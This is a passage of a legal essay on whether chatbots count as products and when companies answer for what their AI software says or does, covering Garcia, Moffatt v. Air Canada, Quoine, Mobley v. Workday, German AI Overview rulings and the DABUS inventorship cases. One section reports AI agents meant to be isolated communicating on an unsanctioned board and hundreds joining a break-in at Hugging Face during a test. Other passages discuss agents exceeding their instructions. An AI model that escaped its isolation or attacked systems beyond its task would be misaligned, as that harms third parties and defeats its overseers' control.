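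For the next sixty years, judges in both countries sorted goods into dangerous things and ordinary ones. A coffee urn and a hair wash counted as dangerous, while an exploding lamp and a steam boiler did not. Donald MacPherson, the plaintiff in *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), was thrown from his car when the wooden spokes of a wheel crumbled. He had bought the car from a dealer and had no contract with Buick, but Judge Benjamin Cardozo ruled for him, writing that precedents from the days of the stagecoach "do not fit the conditions of travel to-day". Cardozo held that anything was a thing of danger if it was reasonably certain to put people at risk when negligently made. That describes most manufactured goods, so little was left of the old rule.

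Edward Levi, a law professor at the University of Chicago, used these cases in *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1949) to explain how legal categories change. Judges first form a category by comparing cases. Once they have a word for it, they decide whether each new case belongs. Eventually the results no longer fit the word, and the category breaks down. No judge has to plan this, because each decides only that a new case resembles an old one, and later judges can choose which resemblance matters. The process can be slow, as in Massachusetts, which kept the old rule until 1946.

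MacPherson still had to prove that Buick had been careless. In 1944 Justice Roger Traynor of California argued, in a separate opinion about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle, that manufacturers should pay for injuries from defects even if they had been careful. His opinion was not binding, but in 1963 he wrote that rule into California law for a unanimous court in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products*. Two years later the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published a similar rule as section 402A of its *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, and most states adopted it. The section does not define "product", but its commentary gives examples such as a car, a water heater and a chair.

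### What depends on the label

If a chatbot is a product, it falls under a body of law that George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) calls "well-developed – some would say 'highly punitive.'" If it is a service, an injured user generally has to rely on negligence.

| | Product | Service |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of liability | strict liability for a defect; negligence is also available | negligence |
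| What the injured person must show | the product was defective and the defect caused the injury | the company owed a duty of care, was careless, and so caused the injury |
| Who may be liable | the manufacturer, makers of defective components, and sellers | mainly whoever provided the service |
| Effect of a disclaimer | usually none on a claim for injury to a person | may limit or defeat the claim, depending on the state |

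The claims against chatbot companies mostly concern *design defects*, which affect every copy of a product, and *failure to warn* of a danger. States use two main tests for a design defect. The first is whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. Adam Raine's parents rely on this test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from the University of Minnesota's law journals. The second is whether the design's risks outweigh its benefits, and it usually requires the plaintiff to describe a safer design the company could have used.

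Suppose a chatbot's safeguards fail after several hours of conversation, and no reasonable testing at the time would have revealed this. The company would have a good defence against a negligence claim, but it could still lose under the consumer expectations test, because users expect the safeguards to keep working. Under the second test, the plaintiff would have to identify a fix, such as a limit on the length of conversations about self-harm. Assessing that fix is close to asking whether the company acted reasonably, so in many design cases the product label matters less than it appears to in the table.

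Whether a chatbot is a product matters more for disclaimers, because OpenAI's argument that it offers ChatGPT "as is" would do little to defeat a strict liability claim over a death.

### The line in Garcia

Character Technologies argued that its app was a service, relying on what McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) call the prevailing theory that software is not a product. Florida's courts had adopted section 402A but had said little about apps, so Judge Conway looked at rulings from elsewhere. Courts had generally refused to treat ideas, words or images as products. Families who blamed a death on a video game or on Dungeons & Dragons had lost for that reason.

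Two Florida cases pointed the other way. In 2022 a state trial judge held that Lyft's app was a product, in a suit by someone hit by a Lyft driver whom the app had allegedly distracted. In 2024 a recommendation in a federal case against Grindr reached a similar conclusion, but the parties ended the case before any judge adopted it, as Conway acknowledged in a footnote. Neither bound her, but she had little else from Florida to cite.

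Conway separated Garcia's complaints about content, such as the characters' sexual messages and remarks about suicide, from her complaints about design. The design complaints were that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or filter out indecent content, and used characters with human mannerisms. Conway held that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She reasoned that conversations may have harmed Setzer, but they were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

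The line between design and content is clear for an age check, which works the same way whatever the characters write. It is much less clear for a character's human mannerisms, which consist largely of the words it uses. Conway's reasoning about causation makes the line even harder to draw, because almost any harmful sentence from a chatbot would be impossible without some choice about its design or training. A court that took this reasoning literally could treat nearly every complaint about content as a complaint about design. The exception for ideas and expressions would then shrink until little was left of it, as the rule in *Winterbottom* did.

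Conway was more definite on this question than on speech, but she was ruling on a motion to dismiss, and only for this lawsuit. Lawyers describe the result differently. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* presents it as a change in the law, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written by defence lawyers, treats whether the chatbot was a product as an open question. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* reports that Conway treated the company's large language model as a product, but her holding was about defects in the app. The difference would matter a great deal to a company that supplies models for other companies' apps.

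### Other courts

The nearest precedents concern social media. In 2023 a federal judge in California let product liability claims proceed against several platforms, comparing some of their features to physical goods. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), *Garcia* applied the same reasoning to a chatbot. California's state courts have been less receptive. One trial judge found Facebook more like a service than a product, and the court in *K.G.M. v. Meta* declined to extend product liability to social media, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, which argues that California should extend it.

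The young woman who sued in *K.G.M.* still won her Los Angeles trial in March 2026, because the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing features that harmed young users. Conway had also let Garcia's negligence claims continue, reasoning that releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the company could control. Plaintiffs can therefore win without the product label, which weakens the claim that a ruling on it will determine what AI companies have to do. The label could still decide cases in which the company took reasonable care.

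The question is now before courts in several ChatGPT cases. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated twelve lawsuits against OpenAI, as National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports. The proceeding is officially named *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (California Superior Court, 2026), but the name is not a ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product, just as Davis's headnote was not a ruling on whether a railroad was a person.

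Raine's parents are among the plaintiffs. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused their son's death and says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). If a jury agreed that ChatGPT did not cause the death, the family would lose whether or not the chatbot counts as a product.

A federal judge could rule on the question first. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause *Lyons v. OpenAI*, a wrongful death suit that overlaps with a state case and also includes a strict liability claim (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). But product liability is state law, so a federal judge can only predict what California's supreme court would decide.

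The defendants are contesting the product label. In the suits over the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT "can't be considered a product, much less a defective one", in the words of Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Google, which a father is suing over his son's suicide, argues that product liability does not suit a chatbot's changing outputs (Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026)). Google has a point about content, since a company cannot read every answer in advance the way a manufacturer can inspect a chair before selling it, but the argument does not help against a claim that a chatbot lacked an age check.

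Plaintiffs' lawyers have drafted their complaints to work whether or not courts treat a chatbot as a product. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) makes its design and warning claims twice each, once as strict liability and once as negligence. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), a November suit over a 13-year-old girl's use of Gemini, adds a claim under California's new companion chatbot law. After Conway's order, Eric Goldman warned that early wins of this kind might give plaintiffs false hope, though he also thought such suits might destroy the AI industry.

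### The states' lawsuits

On 1 June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The ten counts include strict liability, negligence, public nuisance and deceptive trade practices, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The state wants damages, court orders and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026)). Clay Calvert, who criticised Conway's speech ruling, expects the complaint to serve as a playbook for other plaintiffs, win or lose, in Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*

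Florida filed its case in state court, so the case could have more reach than *Garcia*. A Florida appeals court could issue a ruling that binds the state's trial judges on whether a chatbot is a product under Florida law. Conway, as a federal judge, could only predict how the state's courts would rule.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Their complaints share lawyers and long passages of text, but each state filed separately, so nine state courts, including Florida's, will consider many of the same claims (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The main charge is that OpenAI said its products were safe when they were not. Texas has also sued under its consumer protection laws (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

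A state can prove that a company deceived its customers without showing that it sold them a product, because consumer protection laws generally cover services too. Courts in these cases may therefore say little about whether a chatbot is a product. Because many courts are considering the same facts, they are also less likely to all follow one early opinion, unless the first judge to rule writes a test that the others find convenient. The states and OpenAI could also settle before any appeals court rules, as Garcia and Character Technologies did.

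### Legislatures and the European directive

Congress could settle the question nationwide. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would define AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court over defective designs and missing warnings. Other proposals would impose liability without classifying AI as a product. Several senators want makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when people misuse the models (Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*), and Florida's attorney general wants fines and payments to victims when a chatbot plays a part in a crime (Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*).

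The European Union has already classed software as a product in its 2024 Product Liability Directive, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet. The directive treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that go on the market after that date. Manufacturers will be liable for harm caused by defects, including medically recognised psychological harm, without proof of fault, and cannot exclude this liability by contract. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release when judging whether it is defective. They may also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the claimant shows that this is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

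The directive's preamble excludes information, such as the contents of media files and e-books, from the category of products. European courts will therefore face much the same problem as Conway did, since a chatbot is software but its output looks like information.

The European definition will probably be harder to undo than any American ruling so far, since a state legislature could override such a ruling with an ordinary statute. EU countries must follow the directive's rules unless it allows an exception, and changing the directive takes a proposal from the European Commission and the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments. The previous directive, from 1985, defined products as "all movables", and lawyers argued for decades about whether that included software before the EU replaced it.

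### How far the category could travel

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training that determine its answers. A company that builds an app on someone else's model depends on those weights much as Buick depended on its supplier's wheels. In *Garcia*, Conway has already allowed a claim that Google was liable as a component maker to proceed, because Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to Character.AI and helped to integrate it. AI Laws' *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* treats this as one of the order's three key questions. If other courts agree, model developers could face strict liability for apps they did not design, but only if the model itself was defective or they took a substantial part in integrating it into the app.

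Conway also set a limit that matters for *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. She wrote that Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had only used technology similar to what Google had made public. That limit applies more clearly to a published research paper than to published weights, because an app built on downloaded weights contains the developer's own work. The developer might still have a defense, since it may have sold nothing and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. American law often excuses a manufacturer when someone else's substantial change to the product caused the injury, though less readily if the change was foreseeable. A plaintiff might therefore argue that releasing a dangerous model with removable safeguards was itself the defect.

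The EU directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into its own product can still be liable for it. The exemption clearly protects a hobbyist but is less certain to protect a large company that gives away model weights to attract customers to its paid services.

Conway's exception for ideas and expressions would protect companies less for AI agents than for chatbots, because a court need not treat an act such as deleting a hospital's records as an idea. But American product liability usually covers injury to people and damage to property, not purely financial losses, so it would mostly not cover an agent's disastrous trade. It also generally applies to goods that a company has put on the market, so it would fit poorly with harm from a system the company was still testing. Iowa's suit includes a separate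 count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Whether an agent is a product is also only part of the question of who is liable for its acts.

Treating a chatbot as a product is likely to meet the most resistance when the claim involves professional advice. A Florida pastor is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). His complaint is about what the chatbot told him, which is hard to separate from ideas and expressions.

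Older cases about printed advice mostly favour OpenAI. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on a mushroom encyclopedia, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that the book's contents were not a product. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result in a 2021 case about an Austrian newspaper, which had injured a reader by advising people to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes.

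But *Winter* also contains a remark that plaintiffs can use. Courts had treated aeronautical charts as products because pilots use them as technical tools, like a compass, and the Ninth Circuit suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed for might also count as a product. The case was about a book, so this suggestion was a dictum. A chatbot sold for checking drug doses looks more like a chart than an encyclopedia, while one that discusses health along with everything else is harder to classify. If a court applied strict liability to medical answers, a company could owe damages for wrong advice even if it had taken every reasonable precaution, whereas a doctor who gave the same advice with proper care would owe nothing.

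## When a company answers for what its software says or does

Software also causes losses that product liability mostly does not cover, such as when a customer gets bad advice, a trade goes through at an absurd price, or a job applicant is screened out before an interview. The person harmed usually has to show that a company is responsible for what its software said or did. Courts have found companies responsible on several legal grounds, which could lead to different results in harder cases.

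One route relies on the word "agent", which has two meanings. A *legal agent* acts for someone else, the principal, and has the power to bind the principal or make it liable. An *AI agent* is software that takes actions towards a goal with little human supervision, which alone does not make it a legal agent. The American Law Institute's 2006 *Restatement (Third) of Agency* says a computer program cannot be a legal agent. It describes programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", but qualifies this with "At present".

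### A refund from Air Canada

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. It also linked to a page that contradicted this. Air Canada later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused Moffatt a refund.

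Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an Air Canada employee represented the airline. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers decided the case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), on written evidence. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. Negligent misrepresentation requires a duty of care, a misleading statement, carelessness, reasonable reliance and a loss.

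Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including the chatbot. Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission" and said that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it.

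The phrase "separate legal entity" was Rivers's description of Air Canada's argument, though commentators often attribute the idea to the airline itself. Business Law Today, an American magazine, calls it a strange argument for the airline to make. Air Canada's own words resemble a standard clause in airline tickets that bars agents, servants and representatives from changing the terms of carriage, so the airline may have meant only that the chatbot had no authority to promise a refund. It relied on its contract terms elsewhere in the case, but that defence failed because it never gave the tribunal a copy of them.

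The decision is also narrower than its best-known passage suggests. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly could still argue that it was not negligent. Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked, so the case may not have involved modern AI.

The tribunal's decisions bind no court, but this one drew attention quickly. Within a week, a participant in an email discussion among private-law scholars in several countries had picked out the passage on separate entities (*Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Daly, 2024). *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a commentary by the Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman, called the decision a milestone but also an "incremental development". *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites it in the same footnote as rulings by the House of Lords and the Supreme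 Court of Canada. The wide citation has probably changed few outcomes, because a company would also have to answer for a careless mistake in a printed leaflet.

### What the programmer knew

*Quoine v. B2C2* (2020) has much more formal authority because Singapore's highest court decided it. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange where B2C2 traded using a computer program. In April 2017 a fault in Quoine's systems left almost no other orders on the exchange, and B2C2's program sold ether for about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

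Quoine argued that the buyers had made a mistake about the price and that B2C2 had taken advantage of it. A contract can fail if one side knew that the other was making a fundamental mistake, but here two programs had made the contracts with no human watching. The majority therefore asked what the programmer of B2C2's software knew between writing it and the trades. He had set the 10-bitcoin price as a safeguard for times when the program lacked market data. The majority found that he had not expected anyone to accept it by mistake, so B2C2 won its contract claim.

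Lord Mance, a British judge sitting on the Singapore court, dissented. In his view, the court should have asked what an honest trader would think on learning of the trades, and such a trader would see at once that something had gone wrong.

The majority's approach made sense because B2C2's program was deterministic: the same inputs always gave the same outputs. A programmer had chosen the price, so his reasons were relevant. An AI agent that negotiates a price may arrive at a figure that nobody chose. If courts still looked only for a programmer's knowledge, they would usually find none, and a company could keep the profits from an obvious mistake because it had left the trading to a less predictable system. Lord Mance's question would be easier to apply to such a system.

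### Workday and its hiring software

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's software. He says every employer rejected him, once at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

The federal laws Mobley relied on define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let his main claims proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. Mobley alleged that employers had handed over to Workday part of their traditional role of rejecting applicants or advancing them to an interview. Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because he had not alleged facts suggesting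 that Workday meant its tools to discriminate, but she let him continue with claims that the tools had a discriminatory effect.

Lin was concerned that some harms would leave nobody liable. At the hearing she asked about a vendor that secretly designs its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers using it would not know, so they would not be discriminating intentionally, and the vendor would also escape liability unless the law treated it as the employers' agent.

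Lin's order treats Workday, the company, as the agent, and its software as the means by which it does the employers' work. On the facts alleged, she wrote, Workday "does qualify as an agent." A vendor does not become an agent whenever a customer misuses its product. If an employer used a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over forty, Lin wrote, the spreadsheet's maker would not be the employer's agent, because a spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire.

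Other sentences in the order are easier to misread. Lin wrote that employers delegate hiring functions "to the algorithmic decision-making tools", and that the law does not distinguish between "an automated agent versus a live human one". She was more precise in June 2026, when she let claims under California's discrimination law proceed and described the actor as "Workday, through its algorithmic decision-making tools" (quoted in Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). She added that Workday's liability under California law does not depend on its customers' liability.

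Workday also did little to contest the main legal point in the 2024 order, that an employer's agent can be liable in its own right. It did not dispute this in its written briefs, and its lawyers objected only at the hearing. Lin ruled that the objection came too late, then explained why she would have rejected it anyway. States defending their tax laws had similarly failed to dispute that a corporation was a person.

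Lin's May 2025 order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025) let Mobley invite other applicants aged forty and over to join his age claim. Workday had objected that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period at issue. Lin limited the group to people whom Workday's AI had scored, sorted, ranked or screened without recommending them. She repeated the spreadsheet example, which excluded anyone screened only by an employer's own criteria.

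The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces these laws, had supported Mobley against Workday's motion to dismiss. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that in April 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to stop using the discriminatory-effect theory. Private plaintiffs can still use it. In March 2026 Lin confirmed that the federal age law covers job applicants, as HR Dive reported. In July she refused to let Workday appeal that question immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

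More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the group and to reject proposed nationwide classes that could include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's arguments. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to judge job by job whether Workday was an agent. It also says that, for most of the 15,000, there is no evidence that its AI features assessed them.

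Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. If she accepts the job-by-job argument, her agency theory would still stand, but few applicants could afford to sue under it.

### From the vendor to the software

Summaries of *Mobley* soon dropped the ruling's qualifications. Later in July 2024, *OFCCP Week In Review* (Fox, Chambers and Hackerott, 2024) said the court had "held" that Workday was an agent, under the heading "No Distinction Between AI & Human Actions". Lin had decided only that Workday would be an agent if Mobley's allegations were true. That October, people at a Wisconsin legislative study meeting received *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* as a handout. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing writes that articles about the March 2026 order made no sense to her, and that she concluded "not much, carry on" after reading the order itself.

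A lawyer or legislator who combined the two headings from July 2024 could easily conclude that a court had held an AI system to be an agent. That misreading might help Workday. In Mobley's case, the employers are the principals and Workday is their agent. If the software were the agent, its principal would most naturally be the employer that used it, and Workday could argue that it was only the manufacturer.

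Lin was interpreting the word "agent" in anti-discrimination statutes. In ordinary agency law, an agent acts under the principal's control, but Lin treated the employers' lack of tight control over Workday as a reason to make Workday separately liable. A careful judge would therefore notice that her reasoning fits poorly with disputes over contracts or accidents.

If courts did treat software as a legal agent, they would have to decide how much of agency law applied to it. Suppose a manufacturer tells an AI agent to buy steel and spend no more than $50,000 on any order, but it places an order for $80,000.

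| Question | If the software is the company's tool | If the software is a legal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Is the $80,000 order binding? | yes, unless the company can prove a mistake that the law recognises | yes, if the company gave the supplier good reason to think the agent had authority |
| The supplier sent a warning that only the software read. Did the company know? | perhaps, if the company had chosen to receive messages that way | usually yes, because a principal counts as knowing what its agent learns on the job |
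| The software causes damage by disobeying instructions. Is the company liable? | yes, if it failed to take proper care | yes, if the agent was acting within its role |
| Who else might owe the supplier money? | perhaps the software's maker | in principle the agent, which owns nothing |

The manufacturer would probably have to honour the order on either view if the supplier did not know about the limit. The two views differ when the company has published the limit. A line on its website stating that "our AI agent cannot agree to orders above $50,000" might remove the agent's authority to accept larger orders, much as Air Canada may have hoped its ticket terms would. A human agent who exceeds their authority can be personally liable to the other side, but software cannot pay, so the supplier would bear the loss.

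Attributing an agent's knowledge to its principal is even harder when the agent is a language model, because the model has been trained on a large share of everything people have published, far more than a human buyer knows. If a company counted as knowing all of that, it could hardly ever plead ignorance. A court that wanted a narrower rule would need a test for which of that information counted as known at the relevant moment. The court in *Quoine* avoided needing such a test by looking to a person's knowledge instead.

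Companies would also gain the defence that an agent had exceeded its instructions. Employers are liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, but usually not for what employees do purely for their own ends. The defence has limits, because an employee can use a forbidden method and still be doing the employer's work. In 1862 an English court held that a bus company could be liable for a driver who had obstructed a rival's bus, although the company had expressly forbidden this. An AI agent that breaks the rules to finish its assigned task looks more like that driver than like an employee acting purely for their own ends.

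Treating software as an employee rather than a tool could also increase a company's liability. An employer pays for harm caused by an employee's carelessness at work even if it chose and supervised the employee well, but a company that uses a tool with proper care often owes nothing.

Legislatures can settle some of these disputes without deciding whether the software is a tool or an agent. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that since October 2026 Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

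### Google's summaries in Munich and Minnesota

In January 2026, Google's search box suggested adding the German word for "scam" to searches for a Munich publisher. People who ran that search saw an AI Overview, a summary that Google's AI writes from search results. It began with "Yes" and accused the publisher of dubious business practices, including subscription traps and frequent name changes. One of its main sources was a law firm's article about other companies.

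On 28 May the Munich regional court issued an interim injunction ordering Google to stop making most of these claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach (LG München I, 2026). German law distinguishes between direct and indirect responsibility for such harm (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*). An ordinary search engine is only indirectly responsible for what it links to, and must act once someone has told it about an obvious violation. The court held Google directly responsible because the overview was Google's own statement.

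The judges' two main reasons were that the overview organised its answer in its own words and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages, and that only Google had influence over the AI that wrote it. They also noted that the publisher could not sue the linked websites, because they had never made the false claims. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, the victim of a less obvious falsehood might have no remedy against anyone. Lin had a similar worry in *Mobley*, but the Munich judges addressed it without calling anyone an agent.

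An injunction of this kind does not require fault, so the court did not ask whether Google had been careless. The judges accepted that Google might have a duty to check a summary only after a complaint, but the publisher had already complained by email and through Google's own form. Anyone who cites the case to show that a company is liable before it receives a complaint is therefore going further than the court needed to.

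The court also gave Google's statement less protection as free expression, because an algorithm had produced it and no person had formed the opinion. Google was responsible for the words as its own but had a weaker right to express them than a human critic would. AI companies in the United States would prefer less responsibility for what their software says and stronger free-speech protection for it.

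Vetrugno sees German courts converging, and lists rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm that reach similar results under different laws. The courts may agree less than this suggests. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) discusses a Berlin decision from a few days later, and the law firm SKW Schwarz compares the Munich ruling with another German decision that took a different approach. Google told Xpert.Digital (2026) that it would appeal. The Hamm court has also allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, whose view will matter far more than any regional court's.

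Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over a similar mistake. It says an AI Overview falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing the company over its sales practices, and that customers cancelled contracts as a result. It is seeking at least $110 million for ordinary defamation, arguing that Google published a false statement of its own.

That theory resembles the one that succeeded in Munich, but Wolf River also has to prove fault because it is seeking damages in an American court. It must show at least that Google was negligent. If the court considers Wolf River a public figure, it must show that Google knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was. No Google employee wrote or read the sentence in advance, so the evidence is likely to concern how Google designed and tested the feature and what it did after complaints.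 A company that leaves a false summary online after a clear warning would have a much weaker defense.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

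California filed *People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation* on 16 November. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public, and that OpenAI's public statements about safety were misleading.

Both allegations are about what OpenAI itself did. On this theory, California has to show what precautions OpenAI should have taken and that they would have made a difference. It does not have to prove that the software was OpenAI's legal agent, or that any of the 700 agents intended or knew anything. A ruling on the precautions and their effect could apply to other companies' tests without settling what an AI agent is in law.

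OpenAI could reply that nobody could have predicted what the agents did. Blycha and colleagues answer this defence in general terms. The law usually requires only that a company could have foreseen the *kind* of harm, not the exact way it came about. Because published incidents already show AI agents exceeding their instructions, they argue that this unpredictability is itself part of the foreseeable risk. If courts agree, "the agent exceeded its instructions" will be a poor defence for a company that took few precautions. The argument will be stronger against the next company than against OpenAI, because a court must judge OpenAI by what it could have known before the break-in.

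### Proposals for a general rule

The simplest proposal is *strict attribution*, which would make whoever deploys an AI agent pay for the harm it does, even if they were careful. Injured people would know whom to sue, and deployers would have a reason to buy insurance. Blycha and colleagues treat this as an open question. They warn that companies may stop using AI agents if they cannot manage or insure the risk. They also propose a register that ties each agent to an identified person or company. Strict attribution also puts the burden on the deployer even when the vendor knows far more about the system. For example, an employer that uses Workday's software may be unable to tell whether it is biased.

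Another option is to borrow from agency law without treating software as a person. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes a Roman precedent. Slaves were not legal persons, but a master could give one a fund, the *peculium*, with which to do business. The master was fully liable for deals he had ordered, but liable only up to the fund's value for other business connected with it. A company could similarly set aside a fixed sum to cover an AI agent's liabilities and tell its trading partners the amount. That might work for contracts, because a supplier can check the sum before agreeing. It would be unfair to a stranger whose computers the agent damaged, since the stranger never accepted the limit.

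Mukherjee and Chang prefer to use evidence about the system to establish human fault. In their example, a user asks an AI system for a report on market trends, and the system creates other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user did not ask for any copying, and the developer did not know about it. Mukherjee and Chang would have a court treat how the system pursued its goals as a proxy for intent, what it could predict as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for reasonable care. The court would then trace how developers, deployers and users were connected to the system and divide responsibility among them.

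The proxy for care is the most convincing of these, because courts already look at safety features when they decide whether a company was negligent. The proxy for intent is more doubtful. A system can pursue a goal that nobody gave it or wanted it to have, and its behaviour is then weak evidence of what any person intended. In *Mobley*, Lin held that even awareness of a discriminatory effect would not amount to intent, so a court that inferred Workday's intent from its software's behaviour would change the law considerably.

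Mukherjee and Chang call their method a legal fiction and insist that it gives AI systems no legal status. But a later judge who reads that a system's goals stood in for "intent" in an earlier case could mistakenly conclude that the court had found the system to have intentions of its own.

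## Whether an AI can be an inventor or an author

Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, says his AI system DABUS invented two things on its own. One is a drinks container with a bumpy, fractal wall that is easy to grip and locks together with others like it. The other is an emergency beacon that flashes about four times a second. Thaler first applied for patents in Britain in 2018 and eventually applied in 18 jurisdictions, naming DABUS as the inventor and himself as the owner.

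His campaign comes unusually close to an experiment, because many legal systems received the same claim about the same two inventions. Patent offices in Britain and the United States did not dispute his account of what DABUS had done, so the judges there had to decide only questions of law. The experiment is imperfect because judges could read one another's rulings, and because countries have similar patent laws after borrowing from the same models and signing the same treaties.

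Thaler argued that he owned whatever DABUS produced, as the owner of a fruit tree owns the fruit. He did not ask for any rights for DABUS itself. The Artificial Inventor Project, the group behind his test cases, also argues that patents on AI-generated inventions would encourage companies to disclose those inventions instead of keeping them secret.

### One claim under many patent laws

In some places Thaler also tried to name himself as the inventor, on the theory that he had caused DABUS to make the inventions.

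| Where | DABUS as inventor | Thaler as inventor |
|---|---|---|
| United States | refused (Federal Circuit, 2022) | undecided |
| United Kingdom | refused (Supreme Court, 2023) | refused (High Court, 2025) |
| South Africa | registered (2021) | did not arise |
| Australia | accepted (2021), then refused on appeal (2022) | undecided |
| European Patent Office | refused (2021) | refused (February 2026) |
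| Germany | refused (2024) | accepted in principle (2024) |
| Switzerland | refused (2025) | accepted in principle (2025) |
| Japan | refused (2025) | undecided |

In March 2026 the project listed further appeals in Brazil, Canada, China, New Zealand and South Korea.

The American dispute depended on the meaning of "individual", the word the US Patent Act has used since 2011 to define an inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals from the whole country, took that meaning from a 2012 Supreme Court case about whether a torture victim's family could sue the Palestinian Authority. The Supreme Court had held that "individual" ordinarily means a human being. Judge Leonard Stark applied that meaning to patents and pointed out that the Patent Act also calls an inventor "himself or herself".

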